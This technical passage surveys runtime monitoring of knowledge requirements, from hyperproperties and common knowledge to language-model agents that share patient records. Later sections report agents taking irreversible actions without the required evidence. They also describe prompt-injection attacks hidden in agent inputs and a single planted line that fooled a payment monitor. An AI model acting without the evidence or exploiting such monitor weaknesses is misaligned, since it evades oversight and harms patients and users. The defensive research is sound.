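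Monitoring with a timed model is still possible even though the general problem is undecidable. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) describes a monitor built on UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata. The monitor handles unobservable events and imprecise timestamps, and it can reach verdicts earlier by using knowledge of the system. Describing these verdicts in terms of what an observer knows remains future work.

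A real-time monitor may also need a timeout so that it can act when no event arrives. In a variant of an example from Bollig, a withdrawal always produces an event within the first minute, and if there is no withdrawal, the first event comes after 100 minutes. If no event has arrived by the end of the first minute, nobody has withdrawn, but a monitor that runs only when an event arrives cannot report this for another 99 minutes.

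A designer checking an ignorance requirement can round all times to whole seconds and use the discrete procedure. The result is reliable only if the observer cannot measure time more precisely than that. If replies take 0.2 seconds when the secret event has happened and 0.4 seconds otherwise, both round to zero and look the same in the model, but an observer with a millisecond clock can tell from the first reply whether the event has happened.

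## Monitoring with several recorded runs

A hospital without a model of its consent service probably still has an archive of logs. Each logged run is a trace that the system can produce, so the archive is a lower approximation of the system. The archive can show that an agent did not know something even when a single log cannot.

### What a second log adds

Suppose the archive contains t1 and t2. Together they refute the knows-whether requirement, although neither does alone. The agent had observed {}{m}{d} in both runs when it shared the record, but the patient had consented only in t1.

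If the hospital recorded t1 in March and t2 in June, the June log also shows that in March the agent did not know of the consent. This could not be determined from the log of t1 alone.

This works only if both runs come from the same system. If the hospital changed its confirmation form in April, the false confirmation in June may have been impossible in March. The agent must also start each run without memories of earlier ones. Otherwise its history in June includes what it saw in March, so it can tell the two runs apart. The archive must also record c, and someone has to establish c from a source the agent can't see, such as a signed form.

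The server example from Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb is similar. Two runs together refute the requirement on the server, one that starts with a query and one that starts by closing the connection. In a keynote on this work at ECOOP (2026), Francalanza discussed how the structure of such a property relates to the number of runs needed for a definite verdict. That number is two for knows-whether and can be three for the requirement about the patient's or the guardian's consent.

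### Grouping runs by what the party observed

One can search an archive for such violations as follows:

1. Take every prefix of every run and delete what the party in question cannot see.
2. Put prefixes that are now identical into the same group.
3. Check each group for a combination of facts that proves a violation.

| Requirement | Whose observations define the groups | A group proves a violation if it contains |
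|---|---|---|
| Knows-whether | the agent's | prefixes that end in a sharing, some with consent and some without |
| Third-party | the officer's | a prefix that ends in a sharing and a prefix without consent |
| Detection within D steps | the agent's | a prefix with a withdrawal at least D steps before its end and a prefix without a withdrawal |

Suppose the archive contains t1, t3 and t4, where t4 has a false confirmation but no sharing. By step 3 the agent has observed something different on each run, so each group has one member, and the search finds no violation of knows-whether. The officer sees only m, so t1 and t4 are in the same group for her. The agent shares the record on t1 and the patient has not consented on t4, which refutes the third-party requirement.

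A set of 1,000 runs contains 499,500 pairs, and if each run has 30 steps, comparing all pairs step by step could take about 15 million comparisons. Grouping needs far less work because the program never compares runs directly. It can store the observations in a tree that branches where they differ, so each run follows one path. Each node records whether a run with consent, a run without consent or a sharing has reached it. The program then visits at most 30,000 nodes for all 1,000 runs. The guardian requirement would involve about 166 million sets of three runs, but the tree is no larger.

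The result depends on recording the agent's view accurately. If every observation includes an exact time, no two runs look the same and the search finds no violations. Deleting the times makes more runs look the same, but if the agent really sees the times, the search may report a violation where the agent did know what it was required to know.

### Why many runs do not confirm the requirement

Suppose the archive contains 1,000 runs with a confirmation, and the patient consented in all of them. If one confirmation in 10,000 is false, there is about a 90% chance that the archive would contain no false ones. Yet the agent would not know that the patient consented in any run that looks the same to it as a run with a false confirmation.

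The same is true of every HyperLTL formula with only universal quantifiers. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018) prove in *Monitoring Hyperproperties* that no finite set of observed prefixes confirms such a formula unless every system satisfies it. A larger archive therefore gives a better chance of finding a violation, but finding none never proves that the agent knows.

### Monitors for HyperLTL

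Grouping works for requirements of a particular form, while general monitors take a HyperLTL formula as input. Agrawal and Bonakdarpour (2016) started this line of work in *Runtime Verification of k-Safety Hyperproperties in HyperLTL*, with requirements whose violation can be shown with at most k prefixes. According to Finkbeiner and colleagues, Agrawal and Bonakdarpour identify monitorable formulas by their syntax and monitor them with an algorithm based on Petri nets, which are graphs in which tokens move between places. The algorithm handles some of the *alternation-free* formulas, whose quantifiers are either all ∀ or all ∃. Brett, Siddique and Bonakdarpour later extended monitoring to all alternation-free formulas.

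Finkbeiner and colleagues distinguish three ways in which runs can reach a monitor.

| Input model | How the runs arrive | Result on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | a fixed number, all at once, step by step | PSPACE-complete to decide for every formula |
| Bounded sequential | one after another, up to a known maximum | PSPACE-complete to decide for every formula |
| Unbounded sequential | one after another, with no maximum | PSPACE-complete to decide for alternation-free formulas; hardly any others are monitorable |

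A growing archive fits the unbounded model. The parallel model fits *secure multi-execution*, which runs several copies of a program at once with different secret inputs. A tester could use it to give two copies of the agent the same confirmation but different answers from the patient. The outcome is evidence about the real system only if that system's environment can produce both runs. A test with a forged confirmation, for example, provides no evidence about System 1, where false confirmations never occur.

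If the number of runs is bounded, a monitor can give a verdict even on formulas that mix ∀ and ∃ by the time the last run arrives. The monitor treats the recorded runs as if they were the whole system. For example, suppose the bound is two, the runs are t1 and t3, and consent is the secret. The monitor reports a violation of the ignorance requirement, because t3 does not look like t1. But if the runs came from System 3, which can also produce t2, the system does meet the requirement.

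The parallel model also allows several monitors to share the work. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* that a central monitor and a corresponding decentralized one behave the same apart from internal steps. An earlier version, *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024), describes the setting as a fixed number of runs that advance together. Its logic allows quantifiers inside temporal operators, where the quantifiers from a knowledge operator usually appear.

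The 2018 version of *Monitoring Hyperproperties* gives a criterion for monitorability that is too strict for knowledge requirements. Under this criterion, a formula with only universal quantifiers is monitorable in the unbounded model exactly when every tuple of prefixes can still develop into a violation. The knows-whether formula fails this test, because t1 and t3 look different from step 2 on and no continuation of that pair can violate it. But the definition of monitorability also allows new runs to arrive, and t1 and t2 would refute the requirement whatever the archive already contains. The proof wrongly treats every tuple in a violating set as a violation, when only one of them has to be. For finite traces, *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition that handles this case correctly. A formula is monitorable if at least one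 finite set of traces violates it and later runs can never undo a violation.

### How RVHyper avoids most comparisons

RVHyper, the tool from Finkbeiner and colleagues, turns the part of the formula after the quantifiers into an automaton. For a formula with two trace variables, it runs one copy of this automaton for each pair of traces and advances every copy as new steps arrive. When a copy detects a violation, the tool returns the pair responsible. An auditor can use this pair as evidence, just as with t1 and t2 for knows-whether.

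One way the tool reduces the number of copies is to check, before monitoring, whether the formula is symmetric (the order of the two traces does not matter) and reflexive (no trace can violate the formula with itself). Knows-whether has both properties, which leaves 499,500 pairs to check for 1,000 runs. The third-party formula has neither, because the pair (t1, t4) violates it but (t4, t1) does not, and t2 violates it when paired with itself. A monitor for that formula therefore has to check all one million ordered pairs.

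During monitoring, the tool can also discard a run that adds no constraints on later ones. For knows-whether, it can discard a finished run without a sharing, because no later run can conflict with it. For the third-party requirement, it has to keep t4 because t1 might still arrive. Without discarding runs, a monitor must store every run it has seen, as *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) points out.

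The third method stores the runs in a tree, so runs with the same beginning share one path and the monitor processes that beginning only once. Finkbeiner and colleagues tested it on simulated hardware circuits to check whether a certain input affects the output. The formula for this check has the same structure as knows-whether. It requires two runs to have equal outputs until their other inputs differ. The output corresponds to the consent, and the other inputs to the agent's observations.

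| Circuit | Runs | Copies, old version | Copies, new version | Time, old version | Time, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1,000 | 499,500 | 127 | 16.9 s | 1.6 s |
| Multiplexer | 1,000 | 499,500 | 32 | 14.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Counter, first test | 1,636 | 1,659,446 | 2 | 28.7 s | 0.4 s |
| Counter, second test | 1,142 | 887,902 | 22,341 | 15.6 s | 0.3 s |

The savings depend on how much the runs have in common. In a second multiplexer test with 82 runs, the number of copies fell only from 3,704 to 1,913. RVHyper's tree also separates runs as soon as they differ in any proposition, even one the agent cannot see. It would separate t1 from t2 at step 1, while a tree built from the agent's observations keeps them together. However, RVHyper accepts any formula with only universal quantifiers.

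### Why the ignorance requirement resists monitoring

Suppose the agent must not learn of the consent. Whether this requirement holds depends on runs that have not been recorded. An archive with t1 and t3 cannot prove a violation, because a later run might be t2, which looks the same to the agent as t1 but has no consent. If the archive already contains t2, it shows no leak so far, but a future run might contain a message that the agent sees only when the patient has consented.

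Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, turn this into an exact test for formulas of the form ∀π ∃π′. G F, where F compares the two traces at a single step. Without a model, such a formula is non-monitorable exactly when F is *serial* and not *reflexive*. F is serial if, whatever propositions hold on the first trace at a step, some set of propositions on the second trace would make F true. F is reflexive if it is true whenever the same propositions hold on both traces.

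In the ignorance formula, F is E_a ∧ ¬s_π′, which holds when the two traces look the same to the agent and the second does not contain the secret event s. This F is serial, because the second trace can be a copy of the first without s. It is not reflexive, because a step with s does not satisfy F when compared with itself. The requirement is therefore non-monitorable.

The proof takes any finite set of observed prefixes and extends it in two ways. In the first, the system contains all traces, so every trace has a matching one without the secret event, and the requirement is met. In the second, the secret event happens on every trace at the first step after the observed prefixes, so no trace without it exists, and the requirement is violated. Both extensions are always possible, so no observation leads to a verdict.

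The two exceptions in the theorem are easy to monitor. If F is reflexive, every trace can serve as its own match, so the formula is true in every system. If F is not serial, a single run can refute the formula by containing a step that nothing could match.

A large archive can still be useful to someone worried about a leak. If all 1,000 recorded confirmations came with real consent, anyone who sees the next confirmation can be nearly certain that it does too. The ignorance requirement allows this near-certainty because it forbids only knowledge.

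### Finding the missing run with a model

To get a verdict on an ∀∃ requirement, Stucki and colleagues take the runs for ∀ from the log and search a model of the system for the runs that ∃ requires. If the model includes everything the system can do and contains no matching run, the violation is certain. For the ignorance requirement, the monitor takes t1 from the log and searches the model for a trace that looks the same to the agent but has no consent. System 1 has no such trace, so the requirement is violated. If the model is finite, a knowledge monitor can check the same thing using its belief sets.

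The case study is data minimisation, the rule in Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that organisations should collect only the data they need. When a program's inputs come from separate sources, the rule requires that, for any two different values of one input, at least one choice of the other inputs makes the results differ. If no choice does, the program never needs to distinguish the two values, so collecting the exact value is excessive.

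One test program calculates the fee for a drive past three toll stations. The rate at each station is 90 from hour 9 to hour 17 and 70 otherwise, with a 20% discount for more than two passengers. In the first two recorded runs, the cars pass the first station at hours 20 and 2. The fee is the same for both hours whatever the other inputs are, so the second run is enough to reveal a violation. The station could report only "day" or "night" instead of the exact hour.

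A monitor without a model could not conclude this, because it would have to allow for a later run in which hours 20 and 2 lead to different fees, even though the program's code rules out such a run. Stucki and colleagues' monitor, *minion*, extracts a logical description of a Java program by symbolic execution, which follows each path through the code with variables in place of actual inputs. For each pair of recorded values, it then uses an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas about numbers and other data, to check whether some choice of the other inputs would make the two values lead to different results. The monitor can report a violation or remain undecided, but it never confirms that a program collects as little as possible.

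The tests covered four Java methods, using sets of 100 runs. Analysing the code took between 2 and 31 seconds per method. With random inputs, minion found a violation in every method in 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. When a preprocessor had reduced each input to what the program needs, minion correctly returned an undecided verdict. In its default mode, it needed 51 seconds to reach this verdict for the program with three toll stations. If minion analyses only a fixed number of a loop's repetitions and the program makes more, it can miss violations unless a programmer adds a description of what the loop preserves.

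*Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, first published in 2025, makes the source of the additional traces part of the specification. This source is a *generator*, a function that constructs candidates for the missing traces from the observed ones. For example, *initial-state opacity* requires every run to have the same public outputs as some run that starts in a public state. The specifier supplies a generator for runs that start in a public state, and the monitor reports a violation if none of them matches the observed outputs. If the generator also constructs runs that the system cannot produce, the monitor may miss violations, but those it reports are real.

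The paper's other main example, *linearizability*, can be monitored without a model. It requires that when several processes use the same data at the same time, the results are the same as if they had taken turns in some order. This is also an ∀∃ requirement, but the match is a reordering of the observed operations, and the monitor can try every reordering because a finite run has only finitely many. Mixing ∀ and ∃ therefore does not by itself prevent monitoring. The ignorance requirement is difficult because the matching trace must be one that the system can actually produce.

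### Common knowledge

Two parties who must act together sometimes need common knowledge, meaning that each is sure that the other is sure, and so on without end. Suppose the agent receives the confirmation m, and a copy e goes to the privacy officer but can get lost. The agent sees only m and the officer sees only e.

| Trace | Steps 1 to 3 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| t5 | {c}{m}{e} | the copy arrives |
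| t6 | {c}{m}{} | the copy gets lost |
| t3 | {}{}{} | nothing |

On t5, both the agent and the officer know of the consent. But the agent cannot distinguish t5 from t6. On t6, the officer does not know of the consent, because the officer cannot distinguish that run from t3, where there is no consent. An archive with these three runs therefore proves that, on t5, the agent does not know that the officer knows, and that the consent is not common knowledge.

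If the officer replies that the copy arrived, the agent confirms the reply, and so on, each extra message that may get lost adds a run to the chain. A finite number of runs is enough to refute common knowledge in each case, but no fixed number is enough for all cases. Because a HyperLTL formula has a fixed number of trace variables, it cannot cover chains of every length. Covering them all requires quantifying over sets of traces.

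Beutner and colleagues build such a set for each run:

1. Start with a set that contains only the run.
2. Add every recorded trace that at least one party cannot distinguish from a trace already in the set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.
4. The fact is common knowledge, as far as the recorded traces show, if it holds on every trace in the set.

Starting from t5, the procedure adds t6 because of the agent and then t3 because of the officer. Since P c fails on t3, the consent is not common knowledge. The procedure takes polynomial time. Without it, a monitor would have to try all 2ⁿ subsets of the n recorded traces.

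A monitor can report this violation as final because later runs can only enlarge the set. Beutner and colleagues use simple rules to identify formulas whose verdicts are stable in this way. Under these rules, negation swaps "stays true" and "stays false", and temporal operators leave both properties unchanged. A universal quantifier over the recorded traces preserves "stays false", and an existential one preserves "stays true".

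Their logic has past operators and allows quantifiers inside temporal operators, so the third-party formula looks almost the same as in the logic of Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat. The rules imply that once this formula is false, it stays false. The ignorance requirement needs an ∃ inside a ∀, so the rules guarantee neither kind of stability, and the monitor never gives a verdict. The rules can miss some monitorable formulas, but no complete test could replace the rules, because monitorability is undecidable in this sequential setting.

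The logic works on finite traces of equal length, which affects whether recorded runs can refute the detection requirement. If the requirement has no deadline, no set of prefixes can refute it while the runs continue, because the agent might still learn of the withdrawal. Once the runs are over, two of them can refute it if one had a withdrawal, the other did not, and they looked the same to the agent until the end. "Eventually" then means "before the session ends", so a specifier should use this version only if the rule requires that.

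The monitoring tool MoSo rechecks the formula each time it receives a new run and reuses earlier results. In one test, a sender and a receiver never reach common knowledge that a message has arrived, because one of them can never tell whether it arrived immediately or one step late. MoSo found this violation in half a second with 35 runs of 20 steps, but needed 231 seconds with 155 runs of 80 steps.

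The other main test uses the muddy children puzzle. Each child can see which of the others have muddy foreheads but cannot see their own. The children communicate in rounds, and it takes as many rounds as there are children for everyone's state to become common knowledge. With nine children and five rounds, MoSo found a violation in 0.4 seconds. Beutner and colleagues report that model checking was possible only for up to four children. The comparison favours monitoring because common knowledge failed in all these timed tests, so the monitor only had to find a counterexample. A model checker must also be able to prove that common knowledge holds.

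With six children, MoSo needed the following number of randomly chosen runs, on average, to find a violation.

| Rounds of communication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs before a violation | 4.3 | 4.3 | 8.1 | 12.7 | 43.3 | 127 |

The children can rule out more possibilities with each round, so fewer pairs of runs still look alike to any of them. After five rounds they are one round short of common knowledge, but an operator who had recorded only 40 runs would probably have found nothing wrong.

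## Applying the procedure to a language-model agent

A language-model agent consists of a model and a surrounding program, the harness. The harness sends text to the model, which replies with a message or a tool call. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Suppose such an agent handles a hospital's correspondence and has a tool that sends patient records to other clinics.

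| Concept | In a language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Step | One call to the model and whatever happens before the next call |
| Observation | All the text the model receives in that call, and the reply it generates |
| Trace | The observations, plus facts outside the text, such as whether the patient consented |
| System | Every trace that can result from what users write, what tools return and what the model generates |

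*SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents faulty tool results, also distinguishes the history visible to the model from the actual state of the environment.

Models usually generate text by random sampling, so an agent given the same input may share a record in one run and not in the next. With unrestricted sampling, every possible tool call has a positive probability, which training can reduce but not bring to zero. Unless something outside the model blocks the call, the system therefore has traces on which the agent shares a record without consent, so the system violates the knows-that requirement.

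Sampling matters less for judging a single run. The model's reply depends only on the text it reads and on chance, so if a trace without consent produces the same text, the model could have made the same call there. Whether the agent knew of the consent depends on what users and tools could have done. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result. If everything an agent may look up has the same distribution in two situations, the agent is equally likely in both to act before asking the user anything.

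They define evidence as the set of environment states that could have produced what the agent observed, which is close to K_a. A claim is settled if it holds in all of these states. In their main example, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and the search shows one reservation but reports two matches. The agent then knows that it cannot tell which reservation the user means. An agent may act under any of three conditions, of which only the first is a knowledge requirement: each claim behind the action is settled, the user has answered a question about it, or the agent discloses the doubt while the action can still be undone.

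### When the context loses the confirmation

A model can process only a limited amount of text. When the history grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary or a selection and from then on sends the model only this shorter text, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can have the same compacted version. The model then cannot tell them apart, so such an agent does not have perfect recall.

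Suppose that a genuine confirmation of consent arrives at step 2, the harness compacts the history at step 3, and the agent shares the record at step 4. The summary contains only "Send the record to the specialist", which it would also contain if no confirmation had arrived. The tool log still shows the confirmation before the sharing, so a monitor that assumes perfect recall reports that the agent knew of the consent. But the text the model received at step 4 also fits a trace without consent, so the log shows more than the agent had available when it acted.

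The monitor should therefore compute knowledge from the text of the latest call, so the log must contain that text. Some agents move old messages to searchable storage. A stored message counts as known only once the agent has fetched it, and *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) summarises research reporting that agents rarely do so.

Studies of compaction have counted lost instructions rather than lost consent messages, and their results vary widely. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 user constraints from 44 real coding sessions and found that about 81% survived. Descriptions of what to build were lost 6.2% of the time, but instructions about what not to do or touch were lost 36.8% of the time. A rule against sharing without consent belongs to the second group. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 17% of user constraints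 survived on average in one test suite. Repeated compaction increases the losses. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of safety rules after one round and 10% by the fifth, despite a prompt to keep them.

Summaries can also add or change content. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary turned this into sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title. A summary that wrongly states that the patient consented has the same effect as a false confirmation in System 3. A summary may also drop the limits of a real consent, so that permission to send a record to one specialist becomes permission to send it to anyone. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that memories lost restrictions on their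 use in 48 of 49 tested combinations of model and memory system. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

A model may also overlook a message that is still in its context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from deletion by compaction. Deleting the confirmation can make K_a P c false, but overlooking it leaves K_a P c true, because K_a describes the information available to the agent, whether or not the agent uses it.

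### Requiring a consent token

Changing the environment can make the requirement checkable. Suppose the consent service issues a token after the patient consents, and let k mean that the agent receives this token. Checking the rule G(d → P k) then requires only the log of one run. If the issuer is *sound*, meaning that it never issues a token without consent, every trace that looks the same to the agent also contains the token and therefore the consent. So a run that satisfies the rule also satisfies the knows-that requirement.

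This reasoning assumes that the agent still has the token when it shares the record. A designer can ensure this by making the token a required argument of the sharing tool. If compaction has removed the token, the agent has to fetch it again. The token must be impossible to guess, since otherwise the model could generate a valid one even if no one had consented.

Whether the issuer is sound depends on who makes the decision. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) argues that confirmation helps only if it comes from outside the model, so a parameter such as "approved: true" that the model fills in itself does not count. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the host program intercepts each tool call and checks the facts against the database. It accepts a user's confirmation only once, and only for the exact action proposed and the state of the database at that time. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), an agent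 can claim that a human approved a specific action only by attaching that person's cryptographic signature for it.

Signatures also help with the third-party requirement. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes authorisations that other parties can verify. If the privacy officer receives the signed consent before the agent shares the record, she knows of the consent too. The log must show that she received the signed consent.

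A token that proves past consent does not show whether that consent was later withdrawn. To establish current consent, the sharing tool has to check for withdrawals at the moment it sends the record. LEANGUARD's link between a confirmation and the database state serves this purpose if a withdrawal changes the relevant state.

A gate at the tool can prevent premature calls without making the agent less useful. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a gate that blocked every call that would change data until a verification step had succeeded. None of 467 such calls went through before verification, compared with 4.3% for the same agent without the gate. The agent completed 49.0% of tasks with the gate and 46.2% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

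No gate can check whether a person who clicked "Allow" understood the question. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully. A token from such a prompt proves only that the person clicked, so the specifier has to decide whether that is what c should mean.

### Modelling more behaviour than the environment has

Without tokens, one can write a finite model of the users and tools and run a knowledge monitor on it. The finite model can allow any tool call, user message or tool result at any step, except where somebody can guarantee a restriction, so it does not have to predict what the language model will do. For example, the hospital might guarantee that its consent registry returns "yes" only if the patient has consented. As long as the finite model contains every real trace, a report that the agent knows of the consent is correct.

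Suppose a user writes that the patient has agreed. The model allows for the user being mistaken, so the monitor's belief set still contains states with and without consent, and sharing at this point sets off the alarm. If the agent first queries the registry and receives a "yes", only states with consent remain. When the harness compacts the history, the monitor can return to the set of all reachable states, which is safe but means the agent must query the registry again.

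The monitor reduces the text to a few propositions, such as "the registry answered yes", and ignores other details that the agent could see. This is also safe for the knows-that requirement. More traces look alike without those details, so the monitor may miss some of the agent's knowledge but cannot report knowledge that the agent lacks. Misreading the text is not safe, for example if the monitor mistakes a forged message for an answer from the registry.

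The model must also describe what each tool does. For example, a search tool that returns only the first match will show one patient even if two have the same name. If the modeller assumes that the tool returns every match, the monitor will wrongly report that the agent knows it has the right patient. Zhao and colleagues had a language model annotate the code of 418 lookup tools. About two in five of the non-benchmark tools that limit the number of results gave no sign that more might exist.

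A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that monitors a knowledge requirement on a language-model agent. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) has the closest design, in which a language model proposes actions, a symbolic guard decides whether they may run, and a layer based on epistemic logic makes the guard's conditions precise.

### Rerunning the scenario without consent

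A tester who can run a copy of the environment can look for a counterexample directly. Suppose the agent shared a record in a run where consent had been given.

1. Take the recorded text of every call to the model, and the model's replies.
2. Restore the starting state, but change the patient's answer to "no".
3. Let the simulated users and tools respond again, while using the model's recorded replies.
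4. Check whether the model would have received exactly the same text up to the sharing.

If it would have, the tester has found a counterpart to t2, and the agent did not know of the consent on the original run. The tester can reuse the recorded replies because identical text gives each reply the same probability as before. The users and tools in the copy must behave only in ways that the real ones can. Message times and random identifiers should stay the same where possible, because changing them could make every rerun look different for reasons unrelated to consent.

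*ReplayRCA* (2026) restores a run reliably by repeating every recorded action and checking that each observation is byte-for-byte identical before changing anything. This check is easy to omit. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a study that recreated 590 earlier states by repeating recorded actions, without measuring whether the states matched. The paper also distinguishes changing the environment from changing the history. Deleting the confirmation from the text would test how the model reacts to a missing confirmation, but to find out whether the agent knew, the tester must change the consent itself and let the environment produce the text.

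A tester who finds no counterexample can put an upper bound on how common they are. Suppose each independent rerun without consent has a probability p of producing the same text. The probability that n reruns contain no counterexample is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, this first falls below 0.05 at n = 299, and it is lower for any larger p. So 299 reruns without a counterexample exclude a rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. This is the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson method, which *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical System* (2019) uses to verify hyperproperties from samples.

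Such a result does not establish knowledge, just as an archive without a counterexample does not. It also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled from. If the simulated clerks never tick the wrong box but real ones sometimes do, even a million reruns would not reveal the problem.

The probability that a given confirmation is false is a different quantity from p. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients refuse and 1% of those refusals produce a false confirmation, while the other 100 patients all consent and produce genuine confirmations. Then 9 of the 109 confirmations are false, or about 8%.

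Reruns can also test the other requirements. A counterexample to knows-that is also a counterexample to knows-whether. For the third-party requirement, the tester compares what the officer sees in each run. For detection within a deadline, the tester removes the withdrawal and compares the texts up to the deadline. For the ignorance requirement, a matching rerun shows that the agent had not learned the secret, so the requirement is met.

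### Temporal logic and information-flow tracking

Existing tools check rules about events in the tool log. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) checked recorded runs against five rules, using a temporal logic with time limits and variables for objects such as payees. One rule requires approval before every destructive action. The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks in the STAC collection and 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the agent's inputs. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs.

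The false alarms were largely due to missing data. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an approval, because each run has only one user message and the user never gets to answer a proposal. A rule that requires approval therefore flags every action it covers. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the user gave permission before the agent changed any data in 52.5% of 1,980 runs, so the same kind of rule could distinguish approved actions from others.

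Kekatos and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could deceive the monitor. One of their rules allows payments only to payees that appeared earlier in account data. Planting a single line that looked like account data reversed the verdict on 94% of the flagged payments. This fell to zero when the monitor accepted payees only from the results of lookups the agent itself had made, with no increase in missed attacks or false alarms. A consent monitor needs the same protection against forged confirmations. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event, including an approval identifier and the source of the data. The fields don't include the text that the model received, so a log with all twelve could still overstate what the agent knew after compaction.

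Other tools check calls before they run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the model, though the model may repeat the call. This raised the average compliance score of five out of seven models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, but slightly lowered it for the other two, which already scored well. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) uses a solver to ensure that every tool call it returns keeps the trace compliant. Elkoussy and Perez note that their logic cannot express hyperproperties. However, a rule about events is enough if the token is sound.

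Information-flow tracking labels data by its origin and follows the labels as the data moves through the agent. FIDES, the planner in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), combines the labels of all messages into one label for the conversation history and checks a policy before each tool call. A runtime monitor can use these labels to check whether a confirmation came from a trusted source. The labels can also help with the ignorance requirement, since an agent cannot learn a secret if it receives nothing that depends on that secret.

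Checking that an agent does not know a secret includes checking for indirect influence, such as a message that arrives only when the secret is true. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares its tracker, NeuroTaint, with FIDES on cases where untrusted data affects an action without appearing in it. NeuroTaint detected 37 of 40 cases and FIDES detected 17. In 140 cases without any influence, NeuroTaint raised one false alarm and FIDES raised 94. Because NeuroTaint missed three cases, its failure to detect a flow does not guarantee that the agent is ignorant of the secret. A detected flow does not prove that the agent knows the secret either, because data can depend on a secret without revealing it.

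| Requirement | Temporal rules on one log | Information-flow tracking | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows-that | can confirm on a run, with a sound token | can check the source of a confirmation | can refute on a run |
| Knows-whether | can confirm on a run, with sound tokens for consent and for final refusal | can check the source of an answer | can refute on a run |
| Third-party | can confirm on a run, if a sound token reached the officer | can check the source of her copy | can refute on a run |
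| Detection within D steps | can confirm on a run, if a sound notice reached the agent | can check the source of a notice | can refute on a run |
| Ignorance | no | can confirm, if it misses no flow | can confirm at a given step of a run |

### Do models act on the information they have?

Zhao and colleagues tested 36 earlier models and, separately, three of the newest from OpenAI and Anthropic on requests like the flight cancellation. The table shows how often the models carried out the irreversible action.

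| Search result | 36 earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One record matches, and the search shows it | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two match, and the search shows one without any sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two match, and the search shows one and the number of matches | 54% | 0% |
| Two match, and the search shows both | 20% | 0% |

In the second row, the models have no information that another record exists. In the third row they do, but the earlier models often acted anyway. Most of these earlier models could report the number of matches when asked, and most of those that could still acted in at least a quarter of their runs. The newest models always opened the other record first. A better model can therefore fix the problem in the third row, but fixing the one in the second row requires a better tool. When Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and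 zip code to τ-bench, and the lookup returned that customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest did so in about a fifth.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) directly checked whether agents had the required evidence before they acted. Its benchmark lists the facts that an agent must establish before each action, such as that a charge is a duplicate and eligible for a refund. The study tested five models, each with two harnesses. On tasks with a single action, agents made between 37.0% and 66.9% of their attempts before the evidence was complete. Once it was complete, nine of the ten model-harness combinations carried out the action correctly at least 93% of the time. This check is close to a test of the knows-that requirement, because a correct action still fails if the agent had not established the necessary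 facts.

They then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 tasks. Three of the combinations still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs, even though they called the affected tool in nearly all of those runs. Such an agent can meet the knows-that requirement on every run where the evidence is present and violate it when the evidence is missing. To find out whether the agent relies on the evidence, a tester has to remove it and see whether the agent still acts.
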